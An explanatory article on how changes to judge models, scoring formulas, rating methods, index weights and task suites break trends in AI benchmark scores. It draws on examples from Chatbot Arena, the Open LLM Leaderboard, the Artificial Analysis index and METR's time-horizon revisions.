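SD is the standard deviation of the scores. Two of the three new judges were more lenient, and the Gemma shift could be due to chance. In two later tests with commercial models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model.

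Gemma's new version scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 SD lower than the old version did, and the strongest third 0.43 SD higher. This is the most serious problem for a trend. If the weak proposals represented the work of older AI models and the strong ones that of newer models, switching to the new judge would widen the gap between them by more than one SD. An analyst who saw only the average shift of 0.11 SD would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

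The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each one, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, but its scores no longer did. In a capability trend, this would look like a plateau, which readers could easily mistake for saturation. The problem did not appear when the same judge reviewed code, and rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in the proposal scores. A prompt that works well with one version of a judge can evidently fail with the next.

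Zhang and Yang recommend converting the old scores if the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, re-marking the old answers if it ranks them differently, and not using the new judge if it no longer distinguishes between them. For Qwen, a straight-line conversion fitted on 40 or more proposals typically removed over three-quarters of the average shift. It explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed, but this matters less for a trend in averages. For Gemma, even 80 proposals were usually too few for an adequate conversion.

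These judges had no answer key, and research proposals are unusually hard to score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that changing the judge had a much smaller effect in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 marked nine models' answers on 22 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then re-marked the same stored answers. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. Some of these tasks require a letter or a true/false answer, which presumably leaves a judge little to decide. A new judge may cause no noticeable version break where the answers are short and definite.

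Similar agreement with human labels doesn't show that two judge models are interchangeable. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model as judges on data with human labels. On the three datasets of paired answers, accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive releases, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But two judges that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of items if they make mistakes on different ones, and their mistakes may favour different models.

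### Judges that change or disappear

Many judges are commercial models that evaluators access through a provider's service. A general name such as "gpt-4.1" can refer to different versions over time, while a dated name refers to one version. Yorke used the general name in May and again in August 2026, and 19.3% of the results differed between the two runs. Repeat runs of the dated version on a single day in October differed on 21.2% of results, so there is no sign that the judge changed between May and August. Without the repeat runs, the 19.3% difference would have looked like strong evidence of a change.

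Even a dated name does not fully guarantee that a judge stays the same, because the provider still controls how the model runs. Zhang and Yang recorded the exact version of the weights for their three open judges, so they could guarantee that those judges did not change, but they could not do this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A provider also cannot withdraw an open judge that someone has already downloaded.

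A judge model is harder to replace than a baseline model when its provider retires it. AlpacaEval stores the baseline's answers, so new models can still be compared with a baseline that no longer runs. Stored outputs cannot replace a judge in the same way, because it has to score each new answer. Maintainers therefore need to score the same set of answers with the old judge and its replacement while the old one is still available. They should also run the old judge on that set twice, so that they can later distinguish a real difference between the judges from the old judge's own inconsistency.

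### Revised criteria in Agent Arena

Agent Arena ranks models by how they behave when real users give them tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records changes to two of its measures within two weeks. The first measure, Steerability, showed until 30 September 2026 how often a model fixed a mistake right after a user had corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right earned none. The revised score covers every turn that can be judged and still penalises repeated corrections more heavily.

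This new criterion probably steepens the trend. Arena says that the newest models need fewer corrections and that the old score gave them no credit for this. But the measure kept its name, so anyone who copies the scores from month to month could miss the break in the series.

On 12 October Arena changed both the grader and the definition of Bash Recovery, which measured how many turns an agent needed to recover from a failed command. Arena had used simple rules to identify commands that failed because of the agent's own mistake, but the rules sometimes counted an empty search result as a failure and missed errors that other commands had hidden. It now uses a judge model, which should be more accurate. The new score measures the number of failures per command. Arena renamed the measure Bash Reliability and reported that many models' scores had shifted.

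Suppose an older model fails on 20 of 200 commands and always recovers on the next turn, while a newer one fails on 2 of 200 and needs three turns to recover each time. The old formula ranks the older model higher. The new formula gives a failure rate of 10% for the older model and 1% for the newer one. Both results are correct, but the old scores can't be converted into the new ones because they don't depend on how often a model fails.

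Arena can still calculate both new measures for earlier sessions if it has the records, and it has promised to publish those scores. To show how much of the Bash shift came from better detection, it would also have to apply the old formula to the failures the judge model found.

### Trend scoring in school tests

School testing uses trend scoring to detect changes in marking. The people who mark written answers to a question in one year may be stricter than those who marked it four years earlier. The new raters therefore also mark a selection of the old answers, preferably mixed in with the new ones so that they treat both alike. Because the old answers haven't changed, a consistent difference between their old and new marks must come from the marking.

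NAEP requires this for its science trend, to show that scoring is comparable across years. The two markings can be eight years apart, as with nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 that raters marked again in 2020 (NAEP, *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*). Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, explain that if the marking of a question has drifted too far, analysts may have to treat the question as a different one in each year or drop it from the later test. They note that the same problem arises when a new version of an automated scoring program replaces an old one.

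The method can mislead when analysts select old answers by their original scores. They often take equal numbers from each score level so that rare scores are well represented. Suppose two graders each accept 90% of correct answers and reject 90% of wrong ones, and make their mistakes independently. If a model is right 20% of the time, each grader accepts 26% of its answers. An analyst now picks 100 answers that the old grader accepted and 100 that it rejected. The new grader will accept about 65 of the first group and about 12 of the second, or 39% of the sample. The old grader accepted 50% of the sample, so the new one looks 11 points stricter even though both have the same error rates.

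This happens because the old grader accepted many wrong answers, and the new grader catches most of them. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that weighting each score level by its share of the original scores removes the bias. In the example, 26% of 65.4% plus 74% of 12.2% gives 26%, the old grader's rate. Donoghue and Sgammato prefer to compare the new marks with a second set of marks from the original occasion, separately for each original score. For a judge model, the second set comes from running the old judge again.

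### Trend scoring with stored model answers

Trend scoring is easy to apply to AI benchmarks, since a judge model can mark old answers at any time and much more cheaply than people can. An evaluator marks stored answers from several generations of models with the new judge, then estimates the shift in scores separately for each model, because a single average would hide a pattern like Gemma's.

If the two judges disagree on a share d of the answers and the score shifts by V, the standard error of the estimated shift from n randomly chosen answers is

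√[(d − V²)/n].

If two graders disagree on 20% of 200 answers and the measured shift is 4 points, the standard error of that shift is 3.1 points, nearly as large as the shift. With 2,000 answers it falls to 1 point. Zhang and Yang propose checking each new judge with about 200 judge calls before using it, which is enough to catch a failure like Mistral's but not to correct a trend precisely. When they checked GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 SD on 48 selected proposals and 0.73 SD on the larger pool. Re-marking every stored answer is safer where possible. The cybersecurity comparison did this with 48,612 calls per model.

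If the judge and the rubric change together, the new judge should mark the old answers twice, once with each rubric. Under the old rubric, the difference between the two judges' marks comes from the change of judge. The difference between the new judge's two sets of marks comes from the change of rubric. Evaluators can then report how much of the break in the trend was a change of standard.

School raters whose marking has drifted can be retrained. The nearest equivalent for a judge model is rewording its prompt, which doesn't always work. Zhang and Yang's reworded prompt raised the spread of the new Mistral judge's scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still at least 42% below its predecessor's.

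### What evaluators need to keep

Which records an evaluator needs depends on what later changes.

| What changes | Records needed to re-mark old models |
|---|---|
| Rules for finding or comparing answers | Full answers, prompt and answer key |
| Judge model | Full answers, questions, any baseline answers, the judge's exact prompt and settings |
| Criteria | Full answers or complete session records, and the old rubric with notes on how raters applied it |
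| Scoring formula | The mark for each answer, and any features the formula uses, such as length |

Regrading old results requires the full text of each response, not only the extracted answer. When the old mathematics checker missed a boxed answer, the extracted value was empty, and only the full text shows that the model was right. AlpacaEval keeps the instruction, both answers, the judge's name, its preference and its raw output for every comparison, so Dubois and colleagues could apply a new formula to models that others had tested earlier.

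Records of how answers were judged also matter. NAEP updates its notes on scoring decisions after each assessment so that trainers in later years know how raters dealt with unusual answers. When Yang and colleagues had two judges debate each verdict, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their program recorded answer A whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict, and it did not save the raw responses or note when this had happened. They acknowledge that, without rerunning the experiment, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the debate and how much from unreadable verdicts.

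## Revised leaderboard and index methods

Leaderboards that combine several benchmarks or many users' votes into one score also change how they calculate it, often while replacing some of the tests.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard averaged the scores of open models on six benchmarks. Hugging Face used one fixed release of the testing software, so scores within that version of the leaderboard were comparable. By 2024 the benchmarks had become less useful, as Hugging Face explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Models were reaching human scores on several of them, and some had trained on data that included GSM8K and TruthfulQA. A bug in the GSM8K test also made the software stop reading a model's answer at the first colon, so some models scored zero even though they later did decently on harder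 mathematics.

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its leaderboard, updated the software and changed the scoring formula. The new tests covered expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), long reasoning puzzles (MuSR), hard competition mathematics, following instructions (IFEval) and a mixture of difficult tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Qwen2-72B-Instruct took first place with an average of 43.02, ahead of Llama 3 70B Instruct with 36.67. Some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. All three changes contributed to these moves, so the 59 places do not measure the effect of the formula alone.

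The new formula sets random guessing to zero. If x is a model's raw score and c is the score expected from guessing,

rescaled score = (x − c)/(1 − c).

On four-option questions, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75 = 60%. A perfect score stays at 100%.

Rescaling also widens the differences between models. If an older model scores 40% on a four-option test and a newer one scores 70%, their rescaled scores are 20 and 60, so a gain of 30 points becomes 40. Gains double on a two-option test, grow by a ninth on a ten-option test and stay the same where models write their own answers. Tests with fewer options therefore count for more in the average than before. Hugging Face reported that Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 15 points below its base model on GPQA, which is 11 points on the raw scale.

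Hugging Face gave an example in which rescaling reverses a ranking. Model A scores 0% on a free-answer test and 52% on a two-option test, and model B scores 10% and 40%. The raw averages are 26 for A and 25 for B. Rescaling turns A's 52% into 4 and B's 40% into −20, so A would still lead, with an average of 2 to B's −5. B leads, by 5 to 2, only if scores below chance count as zero, as Hugging Face's figures for B imply. That rule slightly inflates the scores of weak models, because bad luck can't take them below zero but good luck still raises them. On 200 four-option questions, a model that always guesses would average about 1.6 points instead of zero.

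The second version's mathematics scores also have a break in 2025, when the leaderboard switched to Math-Verify. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models for the leaderboard from 2023 onward and now lists it among its archived projects.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and a company first called LMArena and now Arena took it over. The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single strength R. The probability that users prefer A to B is

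P(A beats B) = 1/[1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)].

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 200 points to every model's rating would not change it. The operators therefore have to choose the overall level of the ratings.

Holding the average rating constant can change the ratings of old models when new ones arrive. Suppose three models have ratings of 900, 1000 and 1100, and the operators keep the average at 1000. A fourth model joins, 200 points stronger than the best of them. To restore the average, all four ratings must drop by 75 points. The old models end up at 825, 925 and 1025, although nobody has voted differently about them. Fixing the rating of one model instead would prevent this shift, provided voters keep judging that model in the same way.

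Comparing ratings from different dates can be badly misleading. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which announced the first leaderboard that May, ranked the small open model Vicuna-13B first with a rating of 1169. In December, LMSYS rated the June version of GPT-4 at 1153 and the larger Vicuna-33B at 1093. Vicuna-13B had earned its higher rating against a weaker pool of models, and LMSYS had changed the rating method in between.

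### From running updates to a joint fit

LMSYS originally used Elo ratings, which chess players use. After each vote, the running version of Elo adjusts a model's rating by

K × (actual result − expected result),

where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K sets the size of the adjustment. With K = 4, beating an equally rated model adds 2 points. Recent votes have the most influence, which suits a chess player whose skill changes but not a model that stays the same. The blogger bryanyzhu notes in *Blog posts* that replaying Arena's votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that a running rating never settles on a model's true strength, while a joint fit does if there is a true strength to find.

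In December 2023 LMSYS switched to a joint fit, which finds the ratings that best explain all the votes together, regardless of their order. The ratings changed little, because LMSYS had already been averaging Elo over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. The main improvement was to the confidence intervals, which had been too wide. With a joint fit, new votes can change a retired model's rating, because they change the estimated strength of the opponents it faced.

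At the same time, LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had listed as one model. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, so users appeared to prefer the older one about 57% of the time. LMSYS suggested three explanations: users really preferred it, Arena's users had changed since July, or the comparison was unfair because the March version had never been compared with the newer models. LMSYS then put the March version back on the site, and it still performed well after 1,000 new votes, which makes a real preference more likely. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same months differed by only 6 points, which also counts against a general change in voting.

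### The adjustment for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same kind of adjustment as length-controlled AlpacaEval to users' votes, but for four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. For each feature, the difference between the two answers is z = (a − b)/(a + b), which LMSYS then standardises. An answer of 520 tokens is almost the same length as one of 500 on this measure, but one of 40 tokens is much longer than one of 20. The model becomes

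log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The fit estimates the γ values together with the strengths, and the ranking uses only the strengths. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with at most 0.031 for the other features.

The adjustment used the same votes, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo from 16th to 11th. Grok-2-mini, a small model from August 2024, had been ten places ahead of the older GPT-4 Turbo and was now seven places behind it.

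LMSYS acknowledged that the adjustment might also remove credit for some real quality. A model that explains its reasoning writes a longer answer, and users may have liked that answer for the explanation. If newer models explain more, the adjusted ranking could understate their progress.

The adjusted ranking was evidently the default by August 2025, when Arena exempted its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the adjusted ranking as the default for text in October 2026.

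### Which changes reached past votes

A joint fit lets the operators apply a new rule to old votes, but some of Arena's revisions reach back further than others.

| Change | Date | Votes it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Joint fit replaces running Elo | December 2023 | All past votes |
| Adjustment for style | August 2024 | Existing votes, with the unadjusted ranking kept |
| Less weight for models that appear often | July 2025 | All votes in the fit |
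| Stricter definition of a coding prompt | October 2025 | Past and new votes |
| More consistent filtering of bad votes | January 2026 | All votes |
| Votes from converted one-model chats | May 2026 | Votes since March 2026 |

One of Arena's filters, tightened in July 2025, limits how often the same prompt can count and discards about 10% of all votes. The January 2026 clean-up changed the rankings very little, although models with few votes could move more.

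The May 2026 change is harder to extend to old models. Arena had begun turning 10% of ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two models. These chats contain longer and harder prompts and more coding. Voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added terms to the fit to correct for both biases. Arena has no votes from these chats before March 2026, so if a model had left the site by then, its ratings are based on a different mix of prompts.

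### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the operators' reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that retired models make Arena's ratings unreliable. They found that Arena had stopped including 205 of 243 public models in comparisons without announcing it, while the official list of retired models had only 47. Of those 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open source. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

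The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the difference in strength between two models stays fixed. If prompts change after a model retires, its old votes no longer show how it would do against current models. Suppose B beats A in 60% of votes on easy prompts, a lead of 70 points, and A then retires. Later, on harder prompts, C beats B in 64% of votes, a lead of 100 points. The joint fit puts C 170 points ahead of A. But if B would have beaten A in 75% of votes on the harder prompts, a lead of 191 points, then C's lead over A there would be 291 points, and the fit would understate progress by 121. If the harder prompts had instead narrowed the gap between A and B, the fit would overstate progress.

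LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promises to mark retired models clearly but does not answer this statistical argument. Arena keeps votes on retired models in the fit, which helps connect old models to new ones but doesn't correct for changing prompts.

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This practice can inflate the published score by chance. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 6 points, the highest rating will be about 12 points too high on average. If the practice becomes more common, newer models gain an advantage that older ones didn't have.

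LMArena replied that the effect is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. This is plausible, because the choice does not affect votes collected after it. An early score can still be too high, and in September 2025 Arena began labelling scores as preliminary until a model had received enough votes after its release.

Another criticism concerned training data. Companies whose models appear more often receive more of Arena's prompts. Singh and colleagues found that training on such data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that a judge model scores Arena-Hard, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment does not show how much such training has raised Arena ratings.

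### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis runs models on a set of benchmarks and publishes a weighted average as its Intelligence Index. The version history from Artificial Analysis lists these main revisions:

| Version | Start | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2024 | First version |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | New major version |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | 5 and 6 August 2025 | New mathematics, instruction-following and long-document tests |
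| 3.0 | September 2025 | Two agent tests added |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Three tests removed and three added; equal weights for four categories |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Three tests upgraded, one removed; more weight on agent tasks |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | New judge model for three tests |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | GPQA Diamond removed; several tests added or replaced |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Three tests added, four removed; new weights |
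| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | All models re-marked on one physics test |

New weights alone can change the measured gap between two models. If w is the weight of a test and x is a model's score on it, changing only the weights alters the gap between models A and B by

sum over all tests of (new w − old w) × [x(B) − x(A)].

Version 4.1 raised the weight of agent tasks from 25% to 34%. If a new model leads an old one by 30 points on those tasks and by 5 on everything else, the reweighting alone widens its lead on the index from 11.25 to 13.5 points.

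The actual revision also changed the tests, and it affected some models more than others. The older scores below come from a copy of the leaderboard dated 7 June 2026 in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*. The newer scores come from the announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026) nine days later.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
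| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |

Claude Opus 4.8 led the older Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4 points on version 4.0 and by 10 on version 4.1. Comparing Gemini's version 4.0 score with Claude's version 4.1 score would instead show a decline of about 1 point.

The move to version 4.0 was larger. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the previous version, a fall of nearly a third. The newsletter datamager compared archived copies of the leaderboard and found that a version change moved scores by 30% on average and up to 50%. Its author promotes a rival index, so these figures need independent confirmation. The fall in the top score is consistent with them, but the models in the table lost only 9 to 22% between versions 4.0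 and 4.1.

Some revisions hardly affect the trend. When Artificial Analysis replaced the judge models in August 2026, most models' scores moved by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. The company updated all its published scores to the new version, so the website did not mix old and new versions. In September, Artificial Analysis explained that it had also held back other revisions to keep the index stable during major model launches.

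The index also contains relative ratings with their own scales. GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, set the rating of human experts at 1000 in June 2026, but a later version set the rating of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the company changed only the formula that turns comparisons into ratings, to account for differences in the judges' reliability. The ratings shifted, but the order of the models stayed largely the same.

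To keep such shifts out of the index, the company freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model, so models added at different times can have ratings from different fits. It converts the rating to a score with (rating − 500)/2000, limited to between 0 and 1, and gives the score a weight of 15%. A 100-point change in the rating therefore changes the index by 0.75 points. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that the published rating may keep changing after the freeze, so it can differ from the one used in the index.

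### Recovering a consistent series

The Open LLM Leaderboard offers two series of scores, each consistent apart from repairs such as the new mathematics checker. Hugging Face archived the results of about 7,400 models from the first version, and models tested on both versions can serve as bridge models. The models are open, so researchers can also run old ones on the new tests. Anyone with the raw scores can apply the rescaling or leave it out. The leaderboard has closed, however, so neither series can show progress since then.

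The safest way to chart a trend from Chatbot Arena is to take a single recent leaderboard and plot each model's rating against its release date. All the ratings then come from the same fit, although old votes still reflect old prompts. Arena also publishes every past leaderboard, with and without the style adjustment for text, so readers can avoid mixing the two. LMArena has released the ranking code, but according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it releases only a fraction of the votes, so outsiders cannot apply a new method to the full history.

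The Artificial Analysis index is the hardest to follow over several years. Its website no longer shows the old leaderboards, according to datamager, whose author had to get them from the Internet Archive. The company publishes scores for each test, so a reader can follow one test for as long as it stays in use, or compare models within one version. But none of the tests in the January 2026 index remained unchanged in the October version, so the separate scores are not enough to calculate the January index for a model tested only on the October version.

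## Re-running old models: METR's time-horizon revisions

Leaderboard operators can apply a new formula to old votes or marks, but when a benchmark's tasks change, evaluators have to retest old models. They first need a way to tell which revisions require this. Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks, gives each benchmark a two-part version number. Its maintainers change the first part, the comparability version, when new results can no longer be fairly compared with old ones. They change the second part, the interface version, when the way a user runs the benchmark changes. Correcting an answer key would change the comparability version, while renaming an option would change only the interface version.

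When the comparability version changes, the evaluator needs bridge models, which are scored on both versions. Evaluators usually run old models on the new version, which also extends the new series back in time. They can also run new models on the old version, and sometimes have to because the old models are no longer available, but the new models may saturate the old tasks.

Changing one part at a time also helps. If the tasks and the harness (the software that runs them) both change, running a few models under all four combinations of old and new shows what each change did. METR did this in January 2026, when it revised the tasks behind its time horizons and replaced its harness.

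### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of AI capability based on how long tasks take people. METR has a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to complete them and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

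METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. For a task of length t, its formula is equivalent to

p(t) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

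To find h and β for a model, METR maximises

sum over all tasks of w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)],

where S is the share of the model's attempts at the task that succeeded and w is the task's weight. Similar tasks belong to the same family, and each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so that large families do not dominate. Adding new tasks can therefore change how much the old ones count. If a family grows from four tasks to nine, the weight of each original task drops from 0.50 to 0.33, while the weight of the whole family rises from 2 to 3.

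*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains that METR fits each model separately before it draws the trend line. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the other models' horizons, whereas adding one to Chatbot Arena can change every model's rating. But a change to a task, or to the human completion time assigned to it, affects every model tested on that task.

### What changed in version 1.1

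Version 1.1 expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human completion time and 13 both. The tasks it removed or rewrote were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human completion times for only five of those 31.

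Where only a task's human time changed, METR could have kept the stored scores and refitted the curve. Models had to make new attempts at the 73 new tasks and the 40 with new definitions, which together made up about half the suite. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, so it ran nearly all the re-estimated models on the new software.

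METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the original series. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major scaffold changes to use the tools. METR also skipped models that were far from the frontier at release, since they were unlikely to affect the trend. It was selective partly because of the work involved. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one or two weeks, including setting up the scaffold and checking the results.

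Seven of the models show how the estimates moved. Horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

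The estimated time horizons of the two oldest models fell and those of all the newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth in time horizons from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, it dropped from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that trend still used the old estimates for models released before 2023.

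METR's two trends since 2023 did not use exactly the same models, but this probably explains none of the difference between them. For the seven models in the table, which have horizons under both versions, a straight-line fit to the logarithm of the horizon against release date gives a doubling time of 174 days for version 1.0 and 138 days for version 1.1, which is also a drop of 21%.

If METR had re-run only the five more recent of these seven models and kept the old horizons for the two GPT-4 models, the fitted doubling time would have been 163 days. The two GPT-4 models account for nearly three-quarters of the increase in slope, yet an evaluator short of time would be most tempted to skip old models like these.

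### Separating the harness from the tasks

METR ran five models on the original tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect. Moving to Inspect lowered the time horizons of GPT-4o from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, o3 from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270 minutes. It raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 59 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes.

Some of these shifts look large, but each estimate has a wide confidence interval. The intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite, and here the tasks were the same. METR therefore used paired tests, which remove differences in difficulty between tasks by comparing a model's two scores on each one. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Only three individual tasks had significantly different scores. METR's explanation is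 that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, and that Vivaria's happened to suit them slightly better.

METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, which completes the four combinations of task set and system. Horizons are again in minutes, and METR rounded most of them.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
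|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation between runs caused most of the changes in version 1.1, and that the harness caused a relatively small share. The results for o3 fit this. The new tasks raised its horizon by 23% with Vivaria and 53% with Inspect, and its horizon on those tasks was almost the same with either harness.

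How much of the drop in GPT-4o's time horizon is due to the harness and how much to the tasks depends on which is changed first. If the harness changes first, it accounts for the drop from 9.2 to 6.0 and the tasks only for the remaining drop to 5, but if the tasks change first, they account for the larger drop. The rounding and noise are too large to tell from one model which change had the larger effect.

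The evidence is cleaner for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI was about to withdraw it, so METR had already run it on the new tasks with the old software. Inspect therefore did not contribute to its 35% drop.

### Why the new tasks gave a steeper trend

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for choosing them. They came from HCAST, one of the collections the suite draws on, and had not been ready for the original paper but later passed METR's quality checks. If the new short tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same length, and the new long tasks are easier, the estimated time horizons of weak models fall and those of strong models rise. METR considers the new suite better overall but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

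The new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but as METR explains, this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two versions share many tasks, their results should have been closer together than the interval suggests.

A later paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), gives a reason to be especially cautious about the oldest models. Nguyen and Fithian used the stored results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI, without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore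 much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Both GPT-4 models have horizons in the flat region, where tasks of quite different lengths are about equally hard for a model. A small difference in success rate can therefore change a model's horizon a lot. The drop from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may correspond to a modest difference in measured ability, yet these two models account for most of the change in slope.

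A few tasks can matter just as much for the most capable models. About 15% of the version 1.1 tasks are public, and METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the fall came from five machine-learning tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Even so, an equally reasonable choice of tasks would have given the leading model of the time a much shorter horizon.

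### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the way it fitted the curves. The procedure had included regularization, a common statistical technique that subtracts a penalty to discourage extreme values. METR had been maximising

10 × (the weighted sum above) − β²

when it meant to maximise the sum alone. The penalty favoured small values of β and made every curve slightly too shallow.

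A shallower fitted curve lengthens the estimated horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, but the suite has too few long tasks to show clearly where its success rate drops to 50%, so the fit has to extrapolate from shorter tasks. A curve through the 80% point reaches 50% at 10.1 hours with β = 0.60 and at 12.4 hours with β = 0.55. For a weak model, most of the evidence comes from tasks longer than its horizon, so the fit extrapolates in the other direction and a shallower curve shortens the horizon.

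Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, so the mistake had made the trend too steep. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling. In version 1.1, the horizon doubles about six and a half times between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so lowering only the newer model's horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time between them by about 5%. The correction matters a good deal for the claim that a model can do 12-hour tasks, but much less for the estimated rate of progress.

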